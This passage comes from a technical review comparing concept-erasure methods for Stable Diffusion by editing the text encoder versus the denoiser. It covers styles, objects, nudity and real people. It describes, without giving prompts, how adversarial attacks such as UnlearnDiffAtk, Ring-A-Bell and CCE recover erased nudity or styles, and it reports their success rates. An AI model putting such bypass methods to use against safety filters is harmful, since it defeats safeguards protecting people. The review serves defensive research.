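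Common words were harder to erase. Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower disappeared early in training, while bananas lasted until the fifth pass. The method failed on "church" and "parachute". Fuchi and Takagi suggest that "church" covers such a wide region of the encoder's output that a slight change can't move all of it.

After the Eiffel Tower edit, the CLIP score for "Eiffel Tower" fell from 0.256 to 0.212. The score for "Tokyo Tower" fell from 0.283 to 0.262, and the score for "Triumphal arch" barely changed. ESD-x reduced the Eiffel Tower score much further, to 0.111, but also reduced the Tokyo Tower score to 0.177. Fuchi and Takagi object to treating the lowest score as the best erasure, because a picture unrelated to the prompt will always score lowest. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves them without a measure of success. An image that scores 0.212 could show a different tower or one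 that still looks rather like the Eiffel Tower, and their evidence is mostly example images.

### Do the attention layer or the MLPs matter more?

Fuchi and Takagi didn't train the whole encoder. Following research on language models, they changed the feed-forward layers, or MLPs, in every block and the self-attention layer in the last one. They then tried other sets of weights on "Snoopy":

| Weights trained | Result for "Snoopy" |
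|---|---|
| W_out in the first self-attention layer | still present after five passes |
| All four matrices in the first self-attention layer | still present after five passes |
| All MLPs | gone by the end of the fifth pass |
| All MLPs and the final self-attention layer | gone earlier |
| The whole encoder | gone earlier |

They conclude that the encoder's knowledge is mainly in the MLPs, whereas Basu and colleagues had located it in the first self-attention layer. Diff-QuickFix erases concepts by changing the same matrix that made no difference in these experiments.

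The disagreement may come from the size of the edits. The MLPs have about 57 million weights, while the first self-attention layer has 2.4 million and its W_out only 0.6 million. Fuchi and Takagi used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so ten steps can't move any weight much more than 0.0001, whichever weights they trained. Training the MLPs could therefore change the prompt embedding far more than training W_out alone. Diff-QuickFix has no such limit because it solves for the change in W_out that the new output requires.

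To separate the effect of an edit's location from the effect of its size, an experimenter would have to train the first attention layer until it changed the embedding as much as the MLPs had. Fuchi and Takagi are fairly careful on this point, writing that *slightly* updating the first layer contributes little. Their comparison also tests only Snoopy and uses no classifier. It is good evidence that a short fine-tune works better when it includes the MLPs, but weak evidence about where the encoder stores information about Snoopy.

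### HiRM: changing the first block to move the last

Lee, Kim and Hwang introduced HiRM in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (ICLR 2026). They first tried a simpler method, training the text encoder's first block to push its own output for nudity-related words towards random vectors. On 931 I2P prompts, this cut the number of images that NudeNet flagged from 231 to 7. But it also badly damaged the model's handling of other prompts, lowering the CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions from 0.310 to 0.187.

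This result also undermines Fuchi and Takagi's assumption that few-shot unlearning would preserve image fidelity because it leaves the U-Net unchanged. A frozen U-Net can still produce poor images if the encoder gives it embeddings unlike those it was trained on.

Lee and colleagues explain the damage with the findings of Diffusion Lens. The early blocks contain a loose collection of features that many prompts share, and the features combine into a definite meaning only later. Pushing the first block's output in a random direction disturbs the shared features along with the target. HiRM therefore keeps the edit in the first block but measures success in the last. Its random version, HiRM-R, minimises

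L(θ₁) = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − c · r_t‖²

where h_t is the final block's representation at token position t, T is the number of positions, r_t is a random direction of length one, and c is a strength, which they set to 500. Only θ₁, the weights of the first block, can change. The other 11 blocks stay frozen, and the error signal passes back through them.

HiRM-S, the semantic version, replaces c · r_t with the representation of an anchor prompt. The anchor for "Van Gogh" could again be "painting", although the style experiments used "An image in photo style". Nudity has no obvious anchor, so Lee and colleagues construct one by subtraction. They take the difference between the representations of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment" as a direction for nudity, and remove it from the representation of a nudity-related prompt.

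The late target gives the first block more freedom. It can make any small change that the later blocks turn into the right final output, and it doesn't have to scramble its own output to satisfy the loss. Lee and colleagues tested this by placing HiRM-R's target in different layers:

| Target of the loss | Images flagged, of 931 | CLIP score on COCO | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 231 | 0.310 | – |
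| Block 1, MLP | 7 | 0.187 | 0.60 |
| Block 2, attention | 34 | 0.258 | 0.38 |
| Block 4, attention | 35 | 0.275 | 0.34 |
| Block 12, MLP | 122 | 0.300 | 0.25 |
| Block 12, attention | 23 | 0.301 | 0.24 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, here the outputs for the same COCO caption before and after the edit, so lower is better. Late targets clearly do less damage, but they don't necessarily erase more. In the last block, targeting the MLP leaves 122 flagged images, while targeting the attention output, as HiRM does, leaves 23.

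The experiment supports the late target more than it supports editing the first block. Every edit in the table is to that block, so the table can't show whether editing another would work as well. Lee and colleagues chose the first block because causal tracing had found the causal state there. Few-shot unlearning suggests that changes distributed across the encoder can also suppress a concept, at least for some words.

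HiRM's loss has no term to protect other concepts. Instead, HiRM relies on short training and changing only one block, which has about 7 million of the encoder's 123 million weights. This seems to be enough for ordinary captions. Across five random seeds, between 19 and 31 images were flagged and the CLIP score stayed between 0.296 and 0.301.

As written, the loss also includes the start marker. The encoder's mask prevents this marker's vector from depending on the words after it, so any change to the vector affects every prompt, including the null prompt. The harm seems small in practice, judging by the scores on COCO.

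### Erasure and retention for styles and objects

Researchers can use UnlearnCanvas to compare these encoder edits with edits to the denoiser. The procedure starts with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles, and a classifier trained on the same pictures. Researchers then erase one concept from the fine-tuned model and generate images from prompts of the form "A Dogs image in Van Gogh style". Lee and colleagues used 51 of the styles and all 20 objects.

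The scores for Diff-QuickFix and HiRM come from new runs, while those for three denoiser-based methods come from *UnlearnCanvas* (2024). ESD fine-tunes the U-Net to steer away from the concept. UCE, like Diff-QuickFix, uses a closed-form solution, but applies it to the U-Net's cross-attention. SalUn trains only the weights that a gradient test identifies as most influential for the concept.

In the table, "erased" is the share of images that the classifier no longer assigns to the target, and "retained" is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind.

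| Method | Component changed | Style erased | Other styles retained | Object erased | Other objects retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | text encoder | 96.40% | 93.91% | 94.00% | 98.37% |
| HiRM-R | text encoder | 95.50% | 89.31% | 93.20% | 98.18% |
| HiRM-S | text encoder | 96.20% | 92.67% | 96.20% | 97.77% |
| ESD | denoiser | 98.58% | 80.97% | 92.15% | 55.78% |
| UCE | denoiser | 98.40% | 60.22% | 94.31% | 39.35% |
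| SalUn | denoiser | 86.26% | 90.39% | 86.91% | 96.35% |

ESD and UCE erase styles slightly better than the encoder edits, but they badly damage other concepts. After UCE erases one object, the classifier recognises fewer than two in five of the others. SalUn preserves about as much as the encoder edits but erases less. The encoder edits are the only methods compared here that score above 90% on erasure without losing many neighbouring concepts.

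The encoder methods score similarly, and Diff-QuickFix slightly outperforms HiRM-S on styles in both erasure and retention. Lee and colleagues point to subtle visual inconsistencies in Diff-QuickFix's example images, which the classifier would miss, but the scores don't suggest that a style needs HiRM's more elaborate target. The objects include broad categories such as trees, dogs and the sea, so breadth alone doesn't explain why few-shot unlearning failed on "church".

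The benchmark favours encoder edits in one respect, because every test prompt names the concept in a fixed sentence and an edit only has to work on that name. No prompt describes swirling skies and thick yellow paint without mentioning Van Gogh. The erasure score also counts any wrong picture as a success. HiRM-S used "Elephant" as an anchor for objects, and an elephant in place of a requested dog would count as a successful erasure.

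Lee and colleagues also compared the encoder's 50 most active neurons for each style before and after HiRM erased Van Gogh. For Van Gogh, the overlap between the two sets was only 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last, while for the other styles it was high. The edit had therefore changed the encoder's response to this name in particular.

Erasing several concepts at once was less precise. Lee and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of six styles and averaged them. The combined encoder still erased the targets 88.33% of the time, but accuracy on other styles dropped to 65.56%. They attribute the drop to the simple averaging and expect better merging methods to help. Basu and colleagues made larger edits, with ten concepts or 50 artists, but their scores mainly measured whether the targets were erased, so their results don't contradict this.

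HiRM-S also held up in two tests that interfere with the denoising process. In one, the erased model finishes images that the original model began, and in the other, extra noise is added to the half-finished image. Over ten objects and three painters' styles, a recognisable target came back in 9.4% and 7.0% of cases with HiRM-S, compared with 42.7% and 21.9% with UCE. HiRM-S leaves the denoiser unchanged, so its advantage must come from the embeddings that guide the process. The result shows that a redirected prompt can pull a half-finished picture away from the target, but it doesn't show that the denoiser is unable to finish it.

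### Nudity is a harder test

Diff-QuickFix reduced the number of images flagged for nudity on the 931 I2P prompts from 231 (24.81%) to 66 (7.09%). It also weakened the match between ordinary captions and their images, lowering the CLIP score on COCO captions from 0.310 to 0.273. HiRM-R, which edits only the same block, did better on both measures, with 23 flagged images and a CLIP score of 0.301.

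On the full I2P set, HiRM-S was close to the best denoiser-based results. NudeNet flagged 0.66% of HiRM-S's images and 0.57% of SalUn's, but HiRM-S had the higher CLIP score, at 0.306 against 0.293. These percentages aren't comparable with those for the 931 prompts, because the full set is less focused on nudity and Lee and colleagues counted fewer body parts there.

The experiments also included Ring-A-Bell, an attack that uses the embeddings of explicit and harmless prompts to find strings that indirectly prompt the model to generate nudity. A vision-language model rated the resulting images from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe). The unedited model averaged 1.18, ESD 1.43, UCE 4.33, Diff-QuickFix 4.54, SalUn 4.85 and HiRM-R 4.88. Diff-QuickFix suppressed nudity at least as well as UCE here, so its main weakness in these experiments is the damage it does to images generated from other prompts.

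HiRM-S has some advantage against Ring-A-Bell, because it builds its anchor from the same kind of embedding difference that Ring-A-Bell uses. This can't fully explain HiRM's success, because HiRM-R uses random targets and also produced no flagged images on either the shortest or the longest set of Ring-A-Bell prompts.

Other attacks were more successful. Of 1,000 prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack, 8.0% still produced nudity with HiRM-R, 3.3% with HiRM-S and 0.9% with SalUn. An attack that optimised 142 prompts with access to each model's weights succeeded against HiRM about 23% of the time. *TEA* (2026), which presents a later text-encoder method, also lists adversarial prompts as a remaining weakness of training-free erasure. AdvUnlearn includes such prompts when training the encoder. HiRM therefore suppresses nudity quite well for ordinary prompts but incompletely under attack.

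### Does nudity resist erasure because it needs no name?

Lee and colleagues think Diff-QuickFix has more trouble with nudity because nudity is more abstract than a style or an object. They say it often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin. A user can ask for a figure stepping out of a bath in the manner of a classical painting and get a nude without using the word "nude". An edit tied to particular words would either miss such requests or have to change so many words that results for ordinary prompts got worse.

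This is plausible, but their data don't test it because they report only totals. A test would compare how well each edit works on I2P prompts that name nudity and on those that only suggest it. If the explanation is right, Diff-QuickFix should do well on the explicit prompts, and most of its failures should come from the others.

The comparison with styles has the same problem. UnlearnCanvas prompts always name the style, while I2P prompts come from real users and needn't mention nudity. The style tests also measure retention by whether a classifier still recognises the other styles, while the nudity tests use a CLIP score on COCO captions. Erasing Van Gogh with Diff-QuickFix might also lower that score, but the comparison doesn't include this figure. A like-for-like test would measure both edits on the same captions and include requests for Van Gogh's style that leave out his name.

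The damage may also have a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues gave the competing methods the same list of nudity terms as HiRM, including "bare", "exposed" and "stripped", which are ordinary words with many harmless uses. In the formula for Diff-QuickFix, each target vector changes the output for every other vector that overlaps with it. Erasing a list of common words could therefore do more damage than erasing one painter's name, even if nudity were no more abstract than a style.

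HiRM-S normally uses keywords to define styles and prompt templates to define nudity, on the grounds that no list of words could cover nudity completely. Lee and colleagues also tried templates on five styles. HiRM-S erased the styles 100% of the time with templates, against 95 to 100% with keywords, and retained other concepts about as well. Templates are evidently good enough for styles, but the experiment doesn't show whether nudity needs them, because it didn't test keywords on nudity.

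HiRM's results limit this explanation, because HiRM erases most of the nudity in I2P by changing only the encoder. The encoder's output for these prompts must therefore usually differ from its output for harmless ones in a way the edit can use, even when the prompt asks for nudity indirectly. If posture and skin came entirely from the denoiser, with no corresponding signal in the prompt embedding, an encoder edit could not remove them selectively.

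### Little evidence on real people

In the main experiment on a real person's face, Basu and colleagues used Diff-QuickFix to map "the President of the US" to Joe Biden. After the edit, the CLIP score between the generated images and a caption naming Donald Trump as president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for a caption naming Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

The president example, like LocoGen's prompts about office-holders, tests the link between a role and a face. The score doesn't show whether the edited model could still draw Trump when a prompt named him. Basu and colleagues mention ReFACT, a concurrent method that also edits the text encoder with a formula, but the president example is their own.

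Fuchi and Takagi come closer to erasing an individual when they remove Grumpy Cat, a real animal with a famous face. After the edit, the model drew an ordinary cat. They also erased Snoopy, R2D2 and Mickey Mouse one after another, and the earlier ones did not return. Proper names like these took fewer training steps to erase than "banana". That is some reason to expect that a celebrity's name would be easy to suppress too, although results from a cat and three fictional characters are weak evidence about human faces.

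HiRM adds little evidence about erasing specific people. Lee and colleagues list the reproduction of private individuals' likenesses among the risks of image models, but their experiments with HiRM alone cover styles, objects and nudity. The closest object category is "Human", which means people in general. To erase 50 celebrities and nudity together, they use SPEED, a method that edits the U-Net, for the faces and HiRM for the nudity.

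A proper test of identity erasure would include people with similar names. Diff-QuickFix takes its vector from the last token of a name, so two people with the same surname may have similar vectors, and erasing one person could also change images of the other. The test would also include prompts that identify someone without naming them, such as by their role in a well-known film.

### Suppressing a concept without locating its appearance

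These results show that editing the CLIP encoder can suppress a style or an object under ordinary prompts, and most nudity as well, but they don't show that the encoder held the information needed to draw any of them.

In the president example, Diff-QuickFix used no picture of Joe Biden. It changed one matrix so that the encoder treated one phrase more like another. The model then drew his face, so it must already have been able to. The edit changed which person the phrase referred to, and the details of the face came from weights elsewhere in the model. Likewise, an edit that makes "Van Gogh" produce an ordinary painting need not have removed any knowledge of his brushwork.

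HiRM-R supports the same conclusion. It erases 95.50% of styles even though its targets are random vectors, which contain no information about a replacement. An encoder edit can succeed by replacing the embedding that the denoiser associates with a concept, even if that embedding is only an arbitrary code.

UnlearnCanvas may contain real examples of this. Its styles include "Vibrant Flow", "Magic Cube" and "Warm Smear", and CLIP's original training is unlikely to have linked those words to the particular look of the benchmark's pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had to learn that look when it was fine-tuned on the benchmark. If the fine-tuning left the text encoder fixed, as is usual for Stable Diffusion, the U-Net learned it. Diff-QuickFix and HiRM still erase the benchmark's styles about 96% of the time on average, which would mean they are suppressing appearances that the encoder never contained.

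CLIP probably learned something about how a Van Gogh looks, and an edit might well disturb that knowledge. But an edit that destroyed visual knowledge could produce the same erasure score as one that only redirected a name, so these experiments don't show which one happened.

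## The same erasure objective applied to each component

The encoder and denoiser methods compared so far differ in both their training loss and the weights they change, so a better score could come from either difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the component in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They trained the U-Net and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same loss and measured how well each resisted attack. Their method, AdvUnlearn, builds on the objective of ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which originally trained only the U-Net.

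### The ESD objective

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference that the prompt makes to the predicted noise. ESD subtracts this difference instead and trains the model to predict the result:

target = ε₀(z_t, ∅) − η · [ε₀(z_t, τ₀(c)) − ε₀(z_t, ∅)]

L_ESD = E ‖ε(z_t, τ(c)) − target‖²

Here c is the concept's name, and the subscript 0 marks a frozen copy of the original model. The strength η sets how far the model should move away from the concept. Zhang and colleagues used η = 1, which makes the target 2ε₀(z_t, ∅) − ε₀(z_t, τ₀(c)). ESD needs no images or anchor concept.

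The loss compares only noise predictions, so it can train either component. Training the U-Net changes ε, training the encoder changes τ, and the target stays the same. Matching the target is easier for the U-Net, which can learn a new response to the old embedding, than for the encoder, which can only change the embedding it passes to the frozen U-Net. There may be no embedding for which the frozen U-Net predicts the target at every noise level, and training the encoder to approximate the target may produce embeddings far from any the U-Net was trained on.

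### Adversarial training with a retain set

ESD trains on the concept's name, and an attacker can look for other prompts that bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn therefore alternates between attack and defence. In the attack step, it searches for a prompt p* that makes the current model behave like the original one did for the concept:

p* = argmin_p E ‖ε(z_t, τ(p)) − ε₀(z_t, τ₀(c))‖²

The search keeps the concept's name and optimises a vector placed in front of it, where the lookup table's output enters the encoder. The search starts from random values and takes 30 steps. In the defence step, AdvUnlearn updates the model's weights once, applying the ESD loss to p* instead of c. It repeats the search and the defence step 1,000 times.

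Zhang and colleagues first tried this on the U-Net without further safeguards. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. They then added a second term to the loss:

L = L_ESD(p*) + γ · E_r ‖ε(z_t, τ(r)) − ε₀(z_t, τ₀(r))‖²

The prompts r come from a retain set of 243 phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. A language model had removed any phrases likely to produce nudity. The new term penalises changes in the model's predictions for these prompts, and γ sets its weight.

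### Four results for nudity

Zhang and colleagues tested the models with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that has access to the model's weights and puts five optimised tokens in front of each prompt. They used NudeNet to detect nudity in the resulting images. They generated 10,000 images from COCO captions to measure FID.

| Method | Component trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 100% | 16.70 |
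| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test set has 142 prompts, so the attack succeeded on 104 prompts against ESD on the U-Net and on only five against ESD on the encoder. But the encoder version's FID of 59.10 means that it had become poor at generating ordinary pictures, and a badly damaged model resists attack almost by default.

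The two AdvUnlearn results make a fairer comparison because their FIDs are almost equal. The attack succeeded on 92 prompts when AdvUnlearn had trained the U-Net and on 30 when it had trained the encoder. This is good evidence that, with this objective, editing the encoder suppresses nudity better with a similar loss of image quality. Editing the encoder also did some harm that FID does not measure, lowering the CLIP score on COCO captions from 0.311 to 0.290. ESD on the U-Net lowered it to 0.302.

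Adversarial training's contribution to the encoder's result is less clear. ESD alone had already reduced the encoder's ASR to 3.52%, and AdvUnlearn raised it while repairing the image quality. The four results don't include an encoder trained with the ESD loss and the retain set but without adversarial prompts. Such an encoder might do nearly as well as AdvUnlearn, or much worse.

### Styles, objects and the number of layers

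For styles and objects, Zhang and colleagues trained only the text encoder with AdvUnlearn and compared it with other methods, most of which edit the U-Net. The table shows the results for ESD and AdvUnlearn under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack. The last column shows AdvUnlearn's attack success rate (ASR) under CCE, an attack that learns a new token vector from pictures of the concept and inserts it into the prompt.

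| Concept | ESD on the U-Net: ASR | FID | AdvUnlearn on the encoder: ASR | FID | AdvUnlearn: ASR under CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 18.71 | 2% | 16.96 | 28% |
| Church | 60% | 20.95 | 6% | 18.06 | 36% |
| Parachute | 58% | 21.40 | 14% | 17.78 | 48% |
| Tench | 48% | 18.12 | 4% | 17.26 | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 24.81 | 8% | 17.92 | 44% |

AdvUnlearn resists UnlearnDiffAtk better than ESD for every concept and does less damage to other images. These results can't show whether the advantage comes from the component or the objective, because AdvUnlearn trains with adversarial prompts and a retain set, and ESD uses neither. The comparison that applies the same objective to each component covers only nudity.

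Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the encoder's layers they trained, starting from the input. For nudity, training more layers made the model more resistant to attack, and training only the first few was not enough. For styles and objects, training only the first layer worked well. They say the nudity result is contrary to Basu and colleagues' finding that an early layer is enough to control the image, but note that Basu and colleagues did not test this under attack.

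Editing the first layer may still be able to erase nudity. HiRM changes only the first block, and an attack with access to the weights succeeded against it about 23% of the time, close to the 21.13% for AdvUnlearn. Editing the first layer may therefore have failed in AdvUnlearn more because of the ESD objective than because of where the encoder processes nudity.

### How fair is the comparison?

Zhang and colleagues expect the encoder to converge faster because it has far fewer weights, so the U-Net may have been less fully trained after the same number of updates. The encoder was also tuned more. In the trials they report, its ASR for nudity ranged from 13.18% to 51.41%, depending on the weight γ, the retain prompts and where the adversarial vector went in the prompt. A similar search might have lowered the U-Net's ASR of 64.79%.

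However, tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even at its worst setting, with an FID of 19.09, the encoder did better than the U-Net on both measures. Removing the retain set from the U-Net's training lowered its ASR only to 43.48% and made its FID much higher.

A more serious problem is that all the attacks work through the prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk adds tokens to it, and even the vector that CCE learns enters before the encoder's first block, so every attack on the edited encoder passes through the edited weights. An attacker who could give the U-Net the original encoder's embedding for "nude" would bypass those weights, but this would not bypass the edits if they were in the U-Net. The low ASR is evidence that editing the encoder suppresses nudity when users control only the prompt, but it is weak evidence that the model can no longer draw nudity.

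The encoder's advantage also depends on the prompt attack. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports several attacks on publicly available versions of ESD and AdvUnlearn. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 32% of the time against ESD and 2% against AdvUnlearn, while CCE succeeded 8% of the time against ESD and 44% against AdvUnlearn. For nudity, CCE worked about equally well against both. Evidently, an edited encoder is easier to bypass with a freely chosen input vector, as in CCE, than with a string of real tokens, as in UnlearnDiffAtk.

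NudeNet adds further uncertainty because it often flags images without explicit nudity, such as male torsos, people covered by clothing and even armour. Using NudeNet, Xiang and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76.1% of the time against ESD and 23.2% against AdvUnlearn, close to the original figures. When they used a stricter test, which combined NudeNet with a vision-language model and counted only recognisable explicit anatomy, the rates fell to 5.6% and 0.7%, compared with 39.8% for the unedited model. The encoder edit still did better, but ESD on the U-Net looks much less like a failure. The stricter test is conservative, and missed four of the 19 explicit images in its calibration set.

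### Encoder losses that ignore the denoiser's predictions

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, argue that the ESD loss is a poor choice for an encoder because it was made for the denoiser. Their own loss uses only embeddings:

L = E_safe ‖τ(p) − τ₀(p)‖ + λ · E_unsafe |cos(τ(p), τ₀(p))|

The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts unchanged, and the second turns the embeddings of unsafe prompts perpendicular to the originals. Hu and colleagues trained the encoder on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a website where users share prompts.

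They chose the cosine after an experiment without any training. Rotating the embeddings of unsafe prompts by a fixed distance reduced the number of exposed body parts in the images by 99.3%, while lengthening the embeddings by the same distance reduced it by only 35.7%. How much nudity the U-Net draws thus depends mainly on the embedding's direction, and changing that direction can suppress nudity without changing the U-Net's weights.

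Hu and colleagues then compared SafeText with six other methods, including MACE, which fine-tunes cross-attention, and SafeGen, which trains the denoiser to produce mosaics in place of explicit images. They measured how many exposed body parts each method removed, and used LPIPS to measure how much the method changed the images for safe prompts.

| Method | Component changed | Nude parts removed, I2P | LPIPS on COCO captions |
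|---|---|---|---|
| SafeText | text encoder | 99.0% | 0.218 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 96.0% | 0.512 |
| MACE | denoiser | 90.8% | 0.522 |
| SafeGen | denoiser | 88.6% | 0.581 |
| ESD | denoiser | 86.7% | 0.502 |

SafeText clearly changes ordinary images least, but the reason seems to be its objective rather than the component it edits. AdvUnlearn also edits the encoder, yet its LPIPS of 0.512 is within the range of the denoiser methods, slightly better than MACE's and slightly worse than ESD's. The first term of SafeText's objective rewards leaving safe prompts unaffected, and its 30,000 safe examples cover a much wider range than AdvUnlearn's 243. The other models were public versions that their developers had trained with different data and aims.

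Two of the three attacks in the same study, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, may also bias the comparison towards encoder edits. Both use a separate, unedited text encoder to find strings whose embeddings resemble those of unsafe prompts. These strings should still produce unsafe embeddings in a model with an edited denoiser if its encoder is similar to the one used in the search, but they may not in a model with an edited encoder. SafeText's resistance doesn't come only from this mismatch between encoders, because it still removed 98.4% of nude parts under SneakyPrompt, which queries each model separately.

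Yin and colleagues go further and write that training the CLIP encoder is "equally effective" as training the denoiser, as well as more efficient and easier to transfer to other models. They support the claim with citations and don't train both components with their own method, S-GRACE. Like AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE alternates between attack and defence. For each adversarial vector a that the attack finds, it then trains the encoder to minimise

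[1 + cos(τ₀(c), τ(a))] + α · [1 − cos(τ₀(a), τ(a))]

The first part moves the embedding away from the concept, while the second keeps it near its original position, so the model should replace the concept with something similar. Another term holds the embeddings of related harmless prompts in place.

Yin and colleagues' results support the claim that editing either component is equally effective for erasing styles. UnlearnDiffAtk never recovered Van Gogh's style from S-GRACE, but it also failed against Receler and STEREO, which both train the denoiser adversarially. For nudity, it succeeded 12.68% of the time against S-GRACE, 30.99% against STEREO and 42.25% against Receler. The CCE attack reversed the order of S-GRACE and STEREO, succeeding 59.86% of the time against S-GRACE and 5.63% against STEREO. STEREO uses vectors from CCE during training, which suggests that the attacks a method trains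 against can matter more than the component it edits.

The details of the objective also matter. In the attack step, S-GRACE includes a term that keeps the adversarial vector close in meaning to the concept. Removing this term raised ASR for nudity from 12.68% to 73.94%, even though the method still edited the encoder. This difference is larger than the one Zhang and colleagues found between the encoder and the U-Net.

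Efficiency is a stronger argument for the encoder. In Yin and colleagues' tests, S-GRACE took four minutes per concept, compared with 40 for STEREO and 90 for Receler, partly because its defence step doesn't involve the U-Net. But AdvUnlearn, which also trains the encoder, took 1,170 minutes. Most of that time went into searching for adversarial prompts, which requires the U-Net's predictions.

### Cross-attention as the border case

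The cross-attention key and value matrices, W_K and W_V, belong to the denoiser, but some edits to them have exactly the same effect as changing the prompt embedding.

Suppose that e is the text vector for "Van Gogh" and e* is the vector for "painting". To make a layer treat e as it used to treat e*, an edit needs new matrices with

W′_K e = W_K e*  and  W′_V e = W_V e*

The layer then computes the same key and value from e as the original layer computes from e*. Its queries come from the image, so they don't change. The attention weights and the layer's output are therefore the same as if the prompt embedding contained e* instead of e.

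For either matrix W, one solution is

W′ = W + W(e* − e)eᵀ / ‖e‖²

Multiplying it by e gives We + W(e* − e) = We*, as required. Taking out the factor W gives

W′ = WA,  with A = I + (e* − e)eᵀ / ‖e‖²

The matrix A depends only on the two text vectors, so the same A works for the keys and values in all 16 cross-attention layers. For any text vector x, the edited layers compute W′x = W(Ax). Because text can enter the U-Net only through these layers, the edited model produces exactly the images that the original would produce if every text vector first passed through A. In the notation used for the whole model,

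G′ ∘ τ = G ∘ (A ∘ τ)

An engineer could multiply the encoder's output by A instead of editing the U-Net, and each prompt would still produce the same picture, with the same side effects.

UCE's closed-form edit changes these two matrices. If its least-squares problem has the same form as the one for Diff-QuickFix, with We*ᵢ as the target for each erased vector eᵢ, the solution also has W as a factor:

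W′ = (λW + Σᵢ We*ᵢeᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = W · (λI + Σᵢ e*ᵢeᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Concepts to preserve only add terms of the same kind. UCE therefore edits the denoiser's weights but acts on the text side. If it removes Van Gogh's style, that is no evidence that the U-Net can no longer produce it.

The algebra may also explain why UCE resists attack poorly. The simple version of A changes a vector x in proportion to its overlap with e, so a vector at right angles to e is unchanged. An attacker needs only a prompt that requests the style through vectors unlike the one for "Van Gogh". The vectors for the end marker and padding can also carry the painter's name, and an edit based on one token's vector may not redirect them fully. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from UCE 96% of the time and nudity 79.58%.

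The equivalence holds for edits to these matrices when all the layers can share one A. Training the 32 matrices freely can change each one differently, so there may be no single replacement for the prompt embedding that has the same effect. Edits to self-attention or convolutions change how the U-Net processes the image itself, so they aren't text-side edits in this sense.

### What cross-attention encodes

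In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) examined how cross-attention layers turn text vectors into image features. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O combine into a single linear map, M = W_O W_V, which determines what a text vector adds to the image features. The keys and queries determine where in the image this is added.

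Bae and colleagues split each map into components by singular value decomposition:

M = Σᵢ σᵢ vᵢ uᵢᵀ

Each component responds to one direction uᵢ in the text vectors and adds a feature vᵢ to the image with strength σᵢ. The components for Van Gogh were found by comparing prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and ranking the components by how much their response changed.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15 to 20% of these components was enough to eliminate a concept, but removing more than 30% could degrade the whole image. Van Gogh and Monet shared some components, which fits the concern that erasing one painter may weaken another. Bae and colleagues also generated images with only a concept's components active. A painter's components produced stylistic patterns without the scene, while those for nudity produced complete human figures.

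The rest of the U-Net was running as usual and could have drawn the figures, so the cross-attention layers may not contain them. The vocabulary entries closest to the nudity components were words such as "nude", "naked" and "topless". The components seem to detect a request for nudity in the text and pass it on as image features, without holding everything needed to draw a body.

Removing components is also close to a text-side edit. If S is the set of removed components in a head, then

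M′ = M − Σ_S σᵢ vᵢ uᵢᵀ = M(I − Σ_S uᵢuᵢᵀ)

Editing a head has the same effect as removing the directions uᵢ from the text vectors before computing the head's values. Each head loses different directions and the keys stay the same, so no single change to the prompt embedding reproduces the edit.

Deleting directions head by head does not consistently erase nudity better than UCE's redirection. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, it reduced the share of nude images from 50.70% to 8.45%, compared with 21.13% for UCE. On the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, 41.05% of images were still nude, compared with 22.11% for UCE.

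### Which denoiser weights to train

VisualErase, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, aims to change what the denoiser does with an image rather than how it responds to a name. They take pictures that contain the concept and edit each one to remove it, for example by turning a Van Gogh into a realistic scene or adding clothes to a nude. They then add noise to the original picture and train the U-Net to denoise it into the edited one. If z is the compressed original, z* the compressed edited version and z_t = α_t z + σ_t n the original with noise n, the U-Net should predict

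(z_t − α_t z*) / σ_t

VisualErase trains this response both with the picture's caption and with the null prompt. A third term preserves the original model's predictions for the edited pictures.

For Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift's face, Xiang and colleagues train all the self-attention and cross-attention projections in the U-Net, 93.5 million weights in total. For nudity, they exclude cross-attention and train the 10% of the remaining weights to which their loss is most sensitive. They also tested alternatives for Van Gogh and nudity. TINA+ in the table is a text-free attack that tries to recover the concept by inverting images through the denoiser.

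| U-Net weights trained | Millions | Van Gogh: UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh: TINA+ | Van Gogh: FID | Nudity: TINA+ | Nudity: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96% | 76% | 14.0 | 42.4% | 14.0 |
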